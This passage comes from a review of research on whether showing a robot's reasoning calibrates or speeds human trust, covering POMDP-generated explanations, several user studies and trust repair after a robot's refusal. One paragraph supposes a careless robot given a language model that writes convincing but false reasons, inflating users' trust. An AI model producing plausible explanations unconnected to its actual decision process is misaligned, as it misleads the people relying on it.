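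Graphics can also convey reasons. In one design that Chen and colleagues described, the vehicles that could reach a target soonest had the largest icons, and an icon's opacity showed how well the vehicle's equipment suited the task. An operator could quickly see why the software had not chosen the nearest vehicle.

Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise with transparency, because an operator who can see that a machine is unreliable should trust it less.

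### Turning a calculation into sentences

Designers can't write a message in advance for every situation a robot might meet. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) used software to generate the messages from the quantities the robot used to choose its action.

Their robot planned with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a mathematical model for choosing actions when some of the facts are hidden. It has six parts:

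- the possible states of the world, some of which the robot can't observe directly
- the actions open to the robot
- transition probabilities, which give the chance that an action will lead to a particular new state
- the observations that its sensors can deliver
- an observation function, which gives the chance of each observation in each state
- rewards, which put a number on how good or bad each result is

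"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. Since the robot can't see the hidden state, it works with a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It updates this belief with every new observation.

The hospital robot's decision fits this model. The hidden state is whether the bed will stay or somebody is about to move it. Suppose that half the beds in this corridor stay, so the robot starts with a belief of 0.5. It then observes a bed that has stood still for eight seconds with nobody holding it. Beds that will stay look like this 80% of the time, and beds that are about to move look like this 20% of the time. The new belief that the bed will stay is

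(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

This is the 80% that appeared in the robot's decision chain. The software uses it to calculate the average cost of each action. Costs are negative rewards, so the detour has the highest average reward because it has the lowest average cost. A full POMDP would also evaluate longer plans, such as waiting ten seconds to look at the bed again.

Wang and colleagues wrote a sentence template for each kind of quantity, and the software filled in the current values. Similar templates would give the hospital robot these sentences:

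| Part of the model | Value in this case | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Detour | "Taking the next corridor." |
| Belief about the state | 0.8 | "80% confident that the bed will stay here." |
| Observation | Still, unattended | "The bed has not moved for eight seconds and nobody is holding it." |
| Observation function | 0.2 | "One in five beds that are about to move looks like this." |
| Transition probability | 0.05 | "Squeezing past has a 5% chance of bumping the bed." |
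| Reward | −70 | "The detour should cost 70 seconds, less than any other option." |

All six sentences come from numbers that helped determine the action, which may not be true when a language model writes a robot's explanations. But each sentence covers only a small part of the calculation. If the nurse reads that the robot is 80% confident that the bed will stay, she still doesn't know why the robot didn't squeeze past. That depended on the 3,000-second penalty the designers had set for a bump.

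### Confidence or sensor readings

Wang and colleagues tested sentences about the robot's confidence and sentences about its observations in an online experiment with a simulated robot. They recruited 160 people and analysed data from 140. Each person completed three missions, with eight buildings to search in each. The robot scanned every building first and declared it safe or dangerous, and the person then chose whether to put on protective gear. Putting it on and taking it off took 30 seconds each. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it was fatally injured, and the team had to start the town again. Entering a building showed whether the robot had been right.

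One version of the robot made no mistakes. Another had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, and about one in six of its verdicts was wrong. Some people received only the verdict, some also received the robot's confidence in it ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and others received the readings from its camera, microphone and weapons sensor. Each person worked with only one version. The table gives the averages for the faulty robot.

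| | Verdict only | With confidence | With sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 87.0% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 97.1% | 93.7% |

Both kinds of explanation significantly affected every measure in the table except the share of recommendations that people followed. With the flawless robot, they had no significant effect on any measure, presumably because people had no bad verdicts to catch.

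The faulty robot's explanations let people work out which verdicts to doubt. If the camera had found no gunmen but the microphone had picked up a hostile conversation, they could put on the gear whatever the verdict. The confidence figure gave a similar warning, since it dropped when the sensors disagreed. People trusted this robot almost as much as the flawless one, whose trust ratings averaged between 6.18 and 6.57, but the reason is less clear. Wang and colleagues suggested that the explanations had made the faulty robot more useful to people by letting them avoid its errors. They averaged the trust ratings over the three missions, so the figures can't show whether trust grew faster.

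People did about equally well with either explanation, but they can't tell from a confidence figure that the camera is broken. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My Looks?*, checked what people had learned about the fault. Their 61 participants, students at an American military school, each completed eight missions with simulated robots that correctly assessed 12 of 15 buildings. In half of the missions, the robots stated how confident they were.

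When the robots gave a confidence figure, the students followed 78.9% of the recommendations instead of 89.3%. The lower figure is close to the robots' accuracy of 80%, but that alone doesn't show good judgement, because following 78.9% of the recommendations at random would have led to the correct decision only about 67% of the time. The students decided correctly 85.1% of the time, compared with 69% without the confidence figure, so they must have been rejecting wrong recommendations more often than correct ones.

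When the robots stated their confidence, however, the students were worse at naming the parts that needed repair. Their average score fell from 0.41 out of 1 to 0.28, although they felt that they understood the robots' decisions better. Wang and colleagues thought that students without the confidence figure had to work out for themselves what was wrong, while the others could let it guide them. A confidence figure may be enough for a nurse who only needs to know when to carry the samples herself, but the technician who repairs the robot needs the sensor readings.

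### A robot that opens medicine bottles

A robot can also display its choice of each step as it works. *A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) compared this kind of live display with others, using a physical robot that opened medicine bottles with safety caps.

The robot learned from 64 demonstrations by people who wore a glove with force sensors. A "symbolic planner" learned which sequences of named actions, such as grasp, push, twist and pull, open a bottle. A "haptic" (touch) model learned to predict the next action from the forces on the robot's gripper. At each step, another program combined the sequence so far with the haptic model's prediction to pick the most likely next action.

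The robot tried to open each of five bottles 31 times with the planner alone, the touch model alone and the two together. Using both worked significantly better than using either alone. The planner and the touch model did about equally well overall on their own, but touch mattered more for a cap the robot had to pinch at particular points. A person watching can't see how hard the gripper is pressing, so a display of its forces might seem to be what an observer needs.

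Edmonds and colleagues then divided 150 people into five groups of 30 and showed them two videos, one in which the robot opened a bottle and one in which it failed. The first group saw only the videos. The second also saw the planner's steps live, the third saw the forces on the gripper live, and the fourth saw both. At the end of each video, the fifth read a short text explaining why the robot had succeeded or failed. Everyone then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new video without any explanation and predicted the robot's next action from eight possibilities.

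| Display | Trust, compared with video only | Predictions, compared with video only |
|---|---|---|
| Action steps | Higher (p = 0.027) | More accurate (p = 0.004) |
| Forces on the gripper | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Both | Higher (p = 0.019) | More accurate (p = 0.002) |
| Text summary | No significant difference | More accurate (p = 0.036) |

The robot performed best when it used touch, but showing people only the touch data didn't raise their trust. Edmonds and colleagues concluded that the parts of a system that improve its performance may differ from those that raise trust. They suspected that the force display was tedious to follow and gave little sense that the robot was acting for reasons. If so, a nurse would gain little from seeing the delivery robot's laser readings, even if its navigation depends on them. Two of the researchers added, in Smithsonian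 magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves*, that designers need to plan for both performance and explanation from the start.

The evidence on trust is weaker than that conclusion suggests. The group that saw the action steps trusted the robot more than the video-only group did, but not significantly more than the group that saw the forces. Five groups allow ten pairwise comparisons, so some differences could look significant by chance. A strict correction would require p-values below 0.005. Two of the differences in prediction meet that standard, but none of the differences in trust do.

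Accurate prediction seems to be a measure of understanding, though Edmonds and colleagues counted it as a second measure of trust. Someone may confidently predict that a clumsy robot is about to twist when it should push, without trusting it. If so, the text summary helped people understand the robot but didn't make them trust it more. The summary was less detailed than the live display of steps and came later, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

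### How much to show

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews five experiments that tested whether information beyond the reasons for a decision helps further. The experiments used simulated military tasks, such as choosing a route for a convoy. In all five, the lowest level of transparency gave only a plan or basic information, and the next level added the reasons for the software's decisions. Higher levels added predictions, uncertainty or further detail.

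Showing people the reasons for a plan generally improved their decisions. In an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, people who saw the reasons accepted 87% of the software's correct recommendations, 11 percentage points more than people who saw only the plan. Showing uncertainty as well raised this to just 89%. In two experiments by Wright and colleagues, further detail made performance worse. For example, their convoy software recommended a new route because of dense fog, and the extra detail was that the fog report was an hour old. Wright and colleagues thought this made the advice ambiguous, because people had to decide whether hour-old fog still mattered.

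The findings on trust conflicted. Mercado and colleagues found that trust rose only when people also saw the uncertainty, whereas Selkowitz and colleagues found that it rose when people saw the reasons and that uncertainty added nothing. *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reported more favourably that performance consistently improved as agents became more transparent, and that people also saw them as more trustworthy. Wright co-authored that paper, but her two experiments that showed people too much detail don't fit its summary, and Bhaskara's account of mixed results seems safer.

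Each step up in these experiments added both more information and a different kind of information, so a drop in performance could mean either that people had too much to read or that the last item confused them. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding the same amount of harmless text instead.

Drivers have even less time to read or listen. Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, put 30 people in a simulated car that drove itself but asked them to take over for events such as fog or roadworks. On the first drive, a small humanoid robot beside them told them at once what was happening and why. On the second, a different robot told them only what was happening, and they could ask for more. For half the drivers all the information was accurate, and for the other half a third of it was wrong.

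The form of the messages did not significantly affect trust ratings or how quickly drivers took over. Eighteen of the 30 drivers preferred to hear everything at once, while others found that distracting. Nine drivers never asked for more on the second drive, and some thought it dangerous to have to ask when they were about to take the wheel.

Taylor and colleagues nevertheless concluded that full explanations could lead to overtrust. With the full messages, drivers obeyed the accurate and inaccurate robots about equally often, but with the short ones they obeyed the inaccurate robots less. The evidence is weak because drivers refused only nine of 240 requests. The full messages also always came first, so drivers with the inaccurate robots may have refused more on the second drive because they had learned to on the first. Obeying a request to take over is also a questionable measure of trust,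 since a driver who distrusts the car has good reason to take the wheel.

Earlier driving studies cited by Taylor and colleagues point to a similar trade-off. Koo and colleagues (2015) found that drivers were least willing to accept messages that described only what the car was doing, but messages that gave both what it was doing and why annoyed them more than either kind alone. Mourant and colleagues (2015) found that longer spoken messages cancelled out the benefit of a reliable collision-avoidance system. Taylor and colleagues also report that, when time is short, people who see all three of Chen's levels trust a system more than people who see only levels 1 and 3, which omit the reasoning, but they understand the situation less well and perform worse. It therefore seems sensible to leave out the reasoning when time is short, even though trust ratings alone would favour keeping it.

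### Before, during or after

People can still learn the robot's reasoning at a calmer time. Miller argued in 2018 that training beforehand and review afterwards can replace explanation in the moment. The bottle experiment lends this some support. People made their predictions without any display, so any help came from what they had seen earlier. Even a text shown after the robot had finished helped them predict what it would do next time.

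What training can cover depends on which parts of the decision chain change from day to day. The hospital robot's rewards, transition probabilities and observation function stay much the same from one corridor to the next. Before the robot's first delivery, a trainer could explain that bumping a bed is heavily penalized and that the robot sometimes mistakes a bed that is about to move for a parked one. The robot's observations, beliefs and actions are new each time, so a trainer can't explain them in advance.

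A trained nurse can often fill in those parts herself. If she sees an unattended bed, she can work out why the robot turned round. If she can't see the reason, such as a low battery or a locked door further on, she needs a message at the time or an explanation later. An end-of-shift review could also include results she never sees, such as when the samples arrived and how long the bed stayed there. This would give her some of the feedback that the people judging melanoma scores lacked, but too late to help with that day's delivery.

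Training can also raise trust without helping people decide when to rely on a machine. Wang, Pynadath and Hill pointed to a 2003 study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people received an explanation before they used an unreliable system. They argued that the explanation served more or less as an excuse for the errors, because it wasn't designed to help people spot them. A trainer who tells the nurses only that "the camera sometimes makes mistakes" would leave them in much the same position. They would need to know which conditions cause the mistakes and how to recognise them.

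Novices need the most explanation, but they have trouble asking for it because they don't know what the robot takes into account. An experienced nurse has already learned many of the rules from watching, so the same messages mostly take up her time. *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot* (Rosenthal and Carter, 2020) found that the effect of an explanation on trust faded over several trials, until people trusted the robot equally whether or not they had received one. In the tally model, a difference in starting trust would fade in the same way.

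A hospital might therefore show new staff the robot's full reasoning for their first few encounters, and later show only the plan and expected arrival time, with an option to tap for the reasons. Because long experience can make staff slow to notice that a robot has changed, the robot should show its full reasoning again after a software update, in an unfamiliar situation, or when its confidence is unusually low.

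## Whether showing the reasoning makes trust grow faster

The hospital robot took a detour and delivered the samples 70 seconds late. A robot that turned away from every obstacle would have produced the same result. A nurse who sees only the result can't tell skill from luck after one delivery, and she may need to see many more deliveries before she can.

### What a visible reason could add

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a reason might help. Suppose the nurse thinks the robot is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful robot delivers on time on 95% of its trips. A careless one does so on 80%, because most corridors are clear. An on-time delivery is therefore only 0.95 / 0.80 = 1.19 times as likely from a careful robot as from a careless one. She would have to see 14 on-time deliveries in a row before the odds that the robot is careful passed 10 to 1.

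This example adds a screen that shows the robot's reasons. It assumes that a careful robot shows a reason that makes sense to her on 90% of trips and a careless robot does so on 30%, whether or not the delivery is punctual. A sensible reason is then three times as likely from a careful robot, so a punctual delivery with a sensible reason multiplies the odds that the robot is careful by 3 × 1.19, or about 3.6. Two such deliveries are enough to pass 10 to 1.

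The screen can also lower her trust after a success. A careful robot would show a reason that makes no sense on 10% of trips, and a careless one would on 70%. If she sees such a reason and the delivery arrives on time, the odds become nearly 6 to 1 that the robot is careless. This fits the theory, cited by Wang and colleagues, that understanding a robot's decisions makes people's trust in it more accurate.

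A reason also gives the nurse an expectation to check, which she would not have had without it. She has worked out from the screen that the robot would wait for a porter holding the bed. When it does wait, she has some evidence that it follows the stated rule. If it turns back anyway, she knows that the rule was wrong or incomplete.

She can also apply the reason to objects she has never seen the robot encounter. A robot that avoids squeezing past beds because a bump could do harm will probably keep clear of wheelchairs too. This inference could save her the most time, but it is also the riskiest, because software that recognises beds well may recognise wheelchairs poorly.

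The earlier tally model, in which trust is the good share of a person's total experience, shows simply how trust could grow faster. Suppose that understanding the robot's reasons doubles the weight the nurse gives each success, from 1 to 2. She again starts with good and bad totals of 2 each.

| Successes seen | Trust, each success counts 1 | Trust, each success counts 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
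| 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Her trust reaches 0.83 after four successes instead of eight. This doubling is hypothetical, since no experiment described here has measured one. If failures keep their weight of 2, her final level of trust also rises, from 0.82 to 0.90 for a robot that succeeds 90% of the time and from 0.43 to 0.60 for one that succeeds 60% of the time.

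A convincing but false reason would have the same effect. The nurse multiplied her odds by three because she assumed that careless robots rarely show sensible reasons. If a manufacturer gave a careless robot a language model that wrote a sensible reason on 90% of trips, the reasons would no longer distinguish the two kinds of robot. But a nurse who didn't know this would keep multiplying by three, and two punctual trips would again convince her. So faster trust doesn't by itself show that people have learned anything about the robot.

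### The treasure hunt

The most direct test of the idea is the treasure game that Luo and colleagues described in 2022, which used a software adviser rather than a robot. Each map had 16 squares and hid one gold bar and one monster, called a wumpus. Some maps also had one or more pits. Players uncovered the map a square at a time, moving only to squares connected to those they had already visited. They gained 500 points for finding the gold and lost 1,000 for meeting the wumpus, and either event ended the map. They also lost 100 points for their first fall into a pit and 10 for every new square they uncovered. A breeze signalled a pit in a neighbouring square, and a stench signalled the wumpus.

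The adviser used these warnings to work out whether each available square held a pit or the wumpus, certainly didn't, or might. It then listed what could be in the square and gave every possibility the same probability. If a square could not hold the wumpus but might hold a pit, the adviser gave a one-third chance each to a pit, the gold and nothing. The expected score was

(−100 + 500 + 0) / 3 = 133.33

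A square that was certainly safe was equally likely to hold gold or nothing, so its expected score was 250. The adviser recommended the square with the highest expected score and chose at random among any that tied.

Without the display, players saw only a red star on the recommended square. With it, they also saw every available square, sorted from best to worst, with the chance of each outcome and the expected score. They could see which options the adviser had rejected and how much lower their expected scores were.

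The calculation was rough. With one gold bar among 16 squares, an unexplored safe square rarely has a 50% chance of holding it. The equal split also oddly ranked a square that might hold either a pit or the wumpus (−150) above one that might hold only the wumpus (−166.67), because adding the pit as a possibility cut the wumpus's assigned probability from a third to a quarter. All of this was visible in the display, so a player who studied it could have learned how the adviser worked and also found reasons to doubt it.

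Luo and colleagues recruited 34 people with an average age of 21. They excluded four because the game malfunctioned and two because their scores were outliers, which left 28. Each person played five maps with the display and five without it, and half the group started with each version. The researchers said that the two versions had different, independent advisers. They also chose maps on which the adviser's own score varied little, to reduce the role of luck.

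Trust rose from map to map with the display (p < .001) but did not change significantly without it (p = .46). Two similar slopes can fall on either side of the threshold for significance, so Luo and colleagues also tested the difference between the slopes directly. That difference was significant (p = .018), which is the best evidence that showing the reasoning makes trust grow faster.

Five maps were too few to tell whether the display brought people to the same level of trust sooner or raised the level they would eventually reach. When the game ended, trust in the unexplained adviser was still about 6.8 out of 9, compared with about 8 with the display. It might have reached 8 after more maps, or never, so the results don't show how many fewer encounters people needed when they had the display.

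Playing both versions may also have affected the ratings. Participants who had the display first might have judged the second adviser more harshly for lacking it. Balancing the order puts each version first equally often but doesn't remove this kind of comparison, whereas testing each version on a separate group would.

Despite the extra trust, Luo and colleagues reported that neither the display nor practice significantly affected players' scores in the search for gold, although the statistics they printed for this result repeat those for acceptance of advice, apparently by mistake. Players accepted more recommendations with the display (p = .01), but they accepted nearly all of them even without it. Chance also affected scores, since a good recommendation could still lead a player into a pit.

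The experiment also did not test whether trust followed the adviser's ability. The adviser was near-optimal, scoring between 80.8% and 95.7% of the best possible result on each map, so Luo and colleagues could only infer that the extra trust was better calibrated. They acknowledged that less capable advisers needed testing. If players were learning from the reasons, the display should make trust in a bad adviser fall faster. If it made trust in a bad adviser rise too, players were probably responding to the neat table of numbers instead.

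### Growth without a display, and a rise that faded

Five years earlier, Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues (2017) had found a different result in *Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation*. Robohub's *Building better trust between humans and machines* (2016) described what appears to be the same experiment while it was still running. The task resembled the drone search behind Guo and Yang's model. An automatic detector showed half the participants only "threat" or "no threat", and showed the other half its confidence as well.

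Luo and colleagues report that trust grew in both groups, even though the people with plain alerts couldn't see the detector's confidence. People can therefore gain trust in a machine without seeing any of its decision chain, though this doesn't rule out faster growth in the other group.

Yang and colleagues also proposed summarizing repeated ratings by the average area under the trust curve, which is roughly the mean of all the ratings. They found that it captured a person's whole experience better than one questionnaire at the end. In the invented ratings from the first section, staff who couldn't see the robot's reasoning and staff whose trust rose more steeply both finished on 6, but the first group averaged 5.0 over the six ratings and the second averaged 5.25. The average reflects the earlier rise, which the final rating misses. It doesn't identify the pattern, though, because staff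 whose trust started higher and staff whose trust reached a higher final level both averaged 5.5.

In *User Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Holliday, Wilson and Stumpf (2016) found a third pattern. They asked 15 students and university staff to label passages of an interview transcript by topic with the help of AutoCoder, a program that learned from their corrections. Some participants saw AutoCoder's labels with explanations that pointed to words, word combinations and punctuation in the passage, while the others saw only the labels. Everyone talked aloud as they worked and rated their trust from 1 to 7 at regular intervals during a 60- to 90-minute session.

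Participants first rated their trust before AutoCoder had labelled anything, which gave a baseline that the treasure game lacked. Among people who saw explanations, trust rose towards the middle of the session and then fell back to its starting level, while it declined among those who did not. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Holliday and colleagues showed detailed ratings for only four people, whom they considered representative but had picked because their comments were the most illuminating.

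Those comments fit the argument for showing reasons better than the ratings do. People who got explanations talked about how good the program was. One thought it was learning, trusted it more, and then lost confidence when "it all started to go a little bit wrong". People who didn't get explanations kept mentioning that they couldn't see how it worked. The explanations seem to have let people judge AutoCoder's ability instead of puzzling over its methods.

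It's harder to say which group ended up with the more accurate opinion of AutoCoder, or whether the rise in trust halfway through the session was progress, because Holliday and colleagues didn't compare the ratings with the program's accuracy. If the program improved and then got worse, the rise and fall in trust among people who saw explanations was a sensible response. If it was poor throughout, the people without explanations were moving towards the right answer, while the others' trust rose without good reason before it fell.

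### Hard tasks and lucky results

Luo and colleagues thought that task difficulty explained why their result differed from the drone experiment. Spotting a threat in a photograph is fairly simple, but working out where a wumpus might be takes several steps of logic. Players who saw only a red star may have struggled to follow the adviser's strategy, in which case their trust would have stalled while players with the display kept gaining trust.

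The odds calculation gives some support to this idea. The nurse needed 14 on-time deliveries because careful and careless robots had similar on-time rates, 95% and 80%. If a careless robot were on time for only 50% of trips, an on-time delivery would be 1.9 times as likely from a careful robot, and she would need just four to pass 10 to 1. She would still need two if the screen also showed sensible reasons. The screen therefore saves her 12 deliveries when results reveal little about the robot, but only two when they reveal a lot.

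On this view, the effect of showing the reasoning depends on how much people can learn from the results, which isn't quite the same as how difficult the task is. A drone alert is either right or wrong, but in the treasure game a player can follow sound advice into a pit or find gold by following poor advice. Even a player who found the logic easy would need many maps to judge the adviser by its scores, but could judge it much sooner by its reasons.

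AutoCoder also partly fits, because deciding which topic a passage belongs to takes judgement, and trust declined among people who saw no reasons. By contrast, Robohub described a simpler task, in which people memorised images and then picked them out from similar ones with advice from a decision aid. At first they trusted reliable aids too little and unreliable ones too much, but with experience their trust came to match the aid's reliability better.

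Other differences between the experiments could explain the results just as well. The detector's display added only a confidence level, while the treasure game's display listed options and their expected scores. The amount of practice may also have differed. Judging by the adviser's scores, the five maps probably involved 20 to 40 recommendations, whereas the similar drone task used for Guo and Yang's model had 100 trials. If the treasure hunters had continued for 100 trials, their trust in the unexplained adviser might have started to grow.

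Unlike the other two, AutoCoder changed as people corrected it, so an early success was less useful for predicting what it would do an hour later. That might explain why trust fell back even with explanations, regardless of task difficulty.

Researchers could test the difficulty explanation by giving one adviser an easy puzzle and a hard one and showing its reasons to half the players in each. If Luo and colleagues are right, showing the reasons should speed up the growth of trust much more on the hard puzzle. Varying luck separately from difficulty would show which of the two matters. The explanation is still a guess, though a reasonable one, because it rests on comparing experiments that differed in several ways at once.

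### How much trust, but not how fast

Most research on transparency compares amounts of trust. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies selected from 1,305 search results covering 2017 to 2024. The average correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it was 0.196, with a 95% interval from 0.174 to 0.218. This correlation accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. The interval describes the uncertainty in the average, so individual studies could lie well outside it.

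The studies mostly concerned software that classified or predicted things, and Atf and Lewis set aside generative AI as a newer problem. Even if the studies had covered exactly the kind of robot discussed here, Atf and Lewis's correlation would not show how fast trust grows. It measures whether people report more trust in more explainable systems when asked. A positive correlation could result from trust that starts higher, rises faster or ends higher.

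A correlation of zero wouldn't settle the question either, because a single late rating can miss an earlier rise in trust, as it did with the invented staff ratings. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) makes a related criticism of research that looks at trust at a single point in time and overlooks how it strengthens or decays from moment to moment.

In Mercado and colleagues' experiment, *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), people directed simulated unmanned vehicles in three blocks of eight missions, with a different level of transparency in each block. A software agent recommended two plans for every mission and was wrong three times in each block. Trust was higher at higher levels of transparency, and people took no longer to respond. But because the experiment compared trust between blocks, it doesn't show whether trust grew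 during the eight missions or was already higher at the first one. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reported two similar experiments, in which trust rose with transparency "only to a degree" and adding information about uncertainty raised it no further.

Rating trust before and after a task at least shows whether it changed. *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports a US Army experiment that did this with a simulated ground vehicle that accompanied soldiers. The researchers divided 45 students into three groups of 15, and everyone watched six scenarios. The status group saw the condition of the vehicle's battery, sensors, mechanics and radio link. The reasoning group also saw zones that would help or hinder the vehicle, such as rough ground or radio jamming. The prediction group saw all of that,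 plus uncertainty and the vehicle's expected condition at the end of the route.

| Group | Trust before | Trust after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | 54.6 | 52.7 | −1.9 |
| Reasoning | 57.2 | 60.7 | +3.5 |
| Prediction | 61.5 | 60.1 | −1.4 |

The scores come from 11 questions worth up to 7 points each. Only the reasoning group gained trust. The groups' changes differed significantly overall (p = .045), but no comparison between individual groups was significant after correction. A second questionnaire showed changes in the same directions but no significant difference (p = .677). Although the researchers had assigned people at random, the groups started almost 7 points apart. That is twice the reasoning group's gain, so the gain could easily be chance.

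The label "reasoning" is also a little generous. The simulated vehicle followed a fixed path, and the zones explained why its battery or radio link had deteriorated, not why it chose a route. Knowing this might stop a soldier from blaming the vehicle for enemy jamming, which is a good reason for trust to hold up, but it doesn't show the soldier that a robot has weighed its options sensibly.

### Recent work with real robots

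The experiments on how trust grows over time all date from before 2025 and used software advisers or simulations. Two later studies used physical robots, one on video and one in person, but neither repeated the test from the treasure game.

In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants a video of Furhat, a talking robot head, acting as a family's healthcare assistant. The robot said it was time for the user's 4 pm medicine, but the user remembered 5 pm. Half the participants saw the robot answer the user's doubts with details from its records, including how the schedule had changed, while the other half saw it stand by 4 pm without giving those details. The researchers also varied how sociable the robot was. They found no significant differences between the four versions on any of five trust scales.

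The robot's records changed what people thought had happened. Without them, 50% of viewers blamed the user, usually for misremembering, and 5% thought another person had changed the robot's information. With them, the shares were 22% and 35%. Among viewers who chose one of the two times, 63% followed the robot when it gave its records and 73% when it didn't, but the difference was not significant. An explanation can apparently change how people understand an event without changing their trust in the robot.

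That null result is weak evidence about how trust grows, because viewers saw the robot only once and could not check whether 4 pm was correct. If a reason helps mainly by making later encounters more informative, one short video could not show that benefit. A fairer test would let people use the robot for a week, rate it each day, and check its reminders.

In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (Young, Lian and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot repeatedly led 12 people along a hallway past chairs and pedestrians. Two of them were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. A language model turned information from the robot into short spoken messages, which came in three versions. One described only the obstacles detected by the robot's camera, every three seconds. Another added the robot's planned route at the same pace. The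 third described both every two seconds and used more camera frames. Each person walked the path in both directions with each version and answered 14 questions about trust after every walk.

Trust differed across the three versions (p = .034). It averaged 3.81 out of 5 when the robot mentioned obstacles and route every three seconds, and 3.49 when it did so every two. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .063), and the comparison tests how often the robot spoke more than whether it gave reasons. Satisfaction with the messages was closely correlated with trust (r = 0.949), but people answered both sets of questions after the same walk, so a good or bad walk would have raised or lowered both scores.

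Every version included messages, so the experiment can't show whether explaining the route made trust grow faster than silence would have. Participants first took a silent practice walk, and a trust questionnaire at that point would have given a useful starting level. Young and colleagues also compared the versions with one another rather than tracking trust from the first walk to the sixth. The ratings they collected could still show whether trust rose over the six walks, but only roughly, because there were just 12 participants.

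The participants' comments are more relevant to the argument for showing reasons. They liked to hear about an obstacle and then what the robot would do about it, and they reported more trust once it had carried out the movement it had announced. Each message made a prediction that they could check over the next few steps. However, the robot sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there, and one participant became less satisfied with its comments after noticing this. Both blind or visually impaired participants also valued how definite the robot sounded. One said that "it wasn't guessing", but a confident tone is a reason to trust the robot only if it is usually right when it sounds confident.

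## What transparency does after an error or a refusal

A robot that people use every day will eventually make a mistake, do something odd or turn down a request. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) defines a trust violation as any machine behaviour that lowers a person's trust, so a sensible but surprising action can be one. Trust repair is whatever the machine then does to regain that trust.

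An explanation could make trust fall less, recover faster or return to a higher level, and each of these can happen without the others. Suppose the nurse's trust in the hospital robot is 8 out of 10 when it makes an error or refuses a request. Without an explanation, her trust falls to 4, climbs to 6 over the next five good deliveries and stays there. With one, it might fall only to 6. It might instead fall to 4 but return to 6 after two deliveries, or fall to 4 and recover slowly but eventually reach 8.

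### A refusal with and without a reason

In *When Robots Say No*, a 2025 study, 38 people played a computer firefighting game with a simulated robot for about 20 minutes. They could put out some fires alone but had to call the robot for others. Halfway through, the robot turned down a call because it was helping a bystander out of the building, out of the player's sight. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the other half read that the robot couldn't come because it had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same for everyone.

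Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at nine points in the game. The fifth rating came straight after the refusal.

| Message | Before the refusal | Straight after | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.11 | 4.26 | 6.21 |
| With the reason | 7.95 | 4.74 | 7.89 |

Trust fell by 3.85 points without the reason and by 3.21 with it, which the researchers considered comparable. With 19 people in each group, the study could have missed a small cushioning effect, but the reason clearly didn't prevent the fall. Players who had read the reason later regained 98% of the trust they had lost, while the others regained 51%. The gap between the groups at the end was significant (p = .026).

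The researchers concluded that trust recovered faster and more fully when players were given the reason. Trust did rise further with the reason over the same four ratings, but the game ended too early to show whether the reason raised the final level of trust or only sped up recovery. After another ten fires, the "I'm busy" group might have stayed near 6 or climbed back to 8. The researchers proposed a longer game to find out.

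Their 20-question trust scale, which players completed before and after the game, gives weaker support. Scores dropped by 6.35 points without the reason and by 5.79 with it. These drops are nearly the same size, but the researchers took them as further evidence for the explanation because only the larger one was significant (p = .047 against p = .090). But on two individual questions, ratings of the robot's integrity and of how far it acted as part of the team, scores rose among players who had read the reason and fell among those who hadn't. That makes sense because a refusal raises more doubt about the robot's willingness to help than about its ability.

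It is less clear why the robot's reason affected trust later when players read it immediately. The researchers suggested that the immediate emotional response to being refused may be separate from the judgement that follows. A simpler possibility is that the robot's return made its reason more believable. When players gave the fifth rating, they were facing a fire without help and could not check the robot's story. The robot then came back, much as its message had implied it would. The other players also saw it return, but they had been told "I'm busy", which gave them little for the return to confirm.

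Players who knew the reason for a refusal seem to have reclassified it later, as if taking it out of the total of bad outcomes. The tally model of trust can't easily represent this, because a failure stays in that total once it has been counted.

The longer message did more than give a reason. It was also more polite than the curt "I'm busy" and implied that help would come later. The study had no third group that read only that the robot was sorry and would come as soon as it could, with no mention of an evacuation, so politeness may explain some of the effect. The game also forced players to keep using the robot for some fires, so their ratings don't show whether they would have kept relying on it by choice.

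### An odd detour

In another experiment with a simulated robot, an explanation did prevent a fall in trust. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people, mostly students, went on a virtual military mission with a four-legged robot that led the way to a supply drop. On a training run, the robot followed the planned route over a bridge. On the real mission, it suddenly left the route because it had detected that the river had dried up and the team could cross the bed. The robot gave half the participants spoken updates throughout and explained the turn, but stayed silent for the rest.

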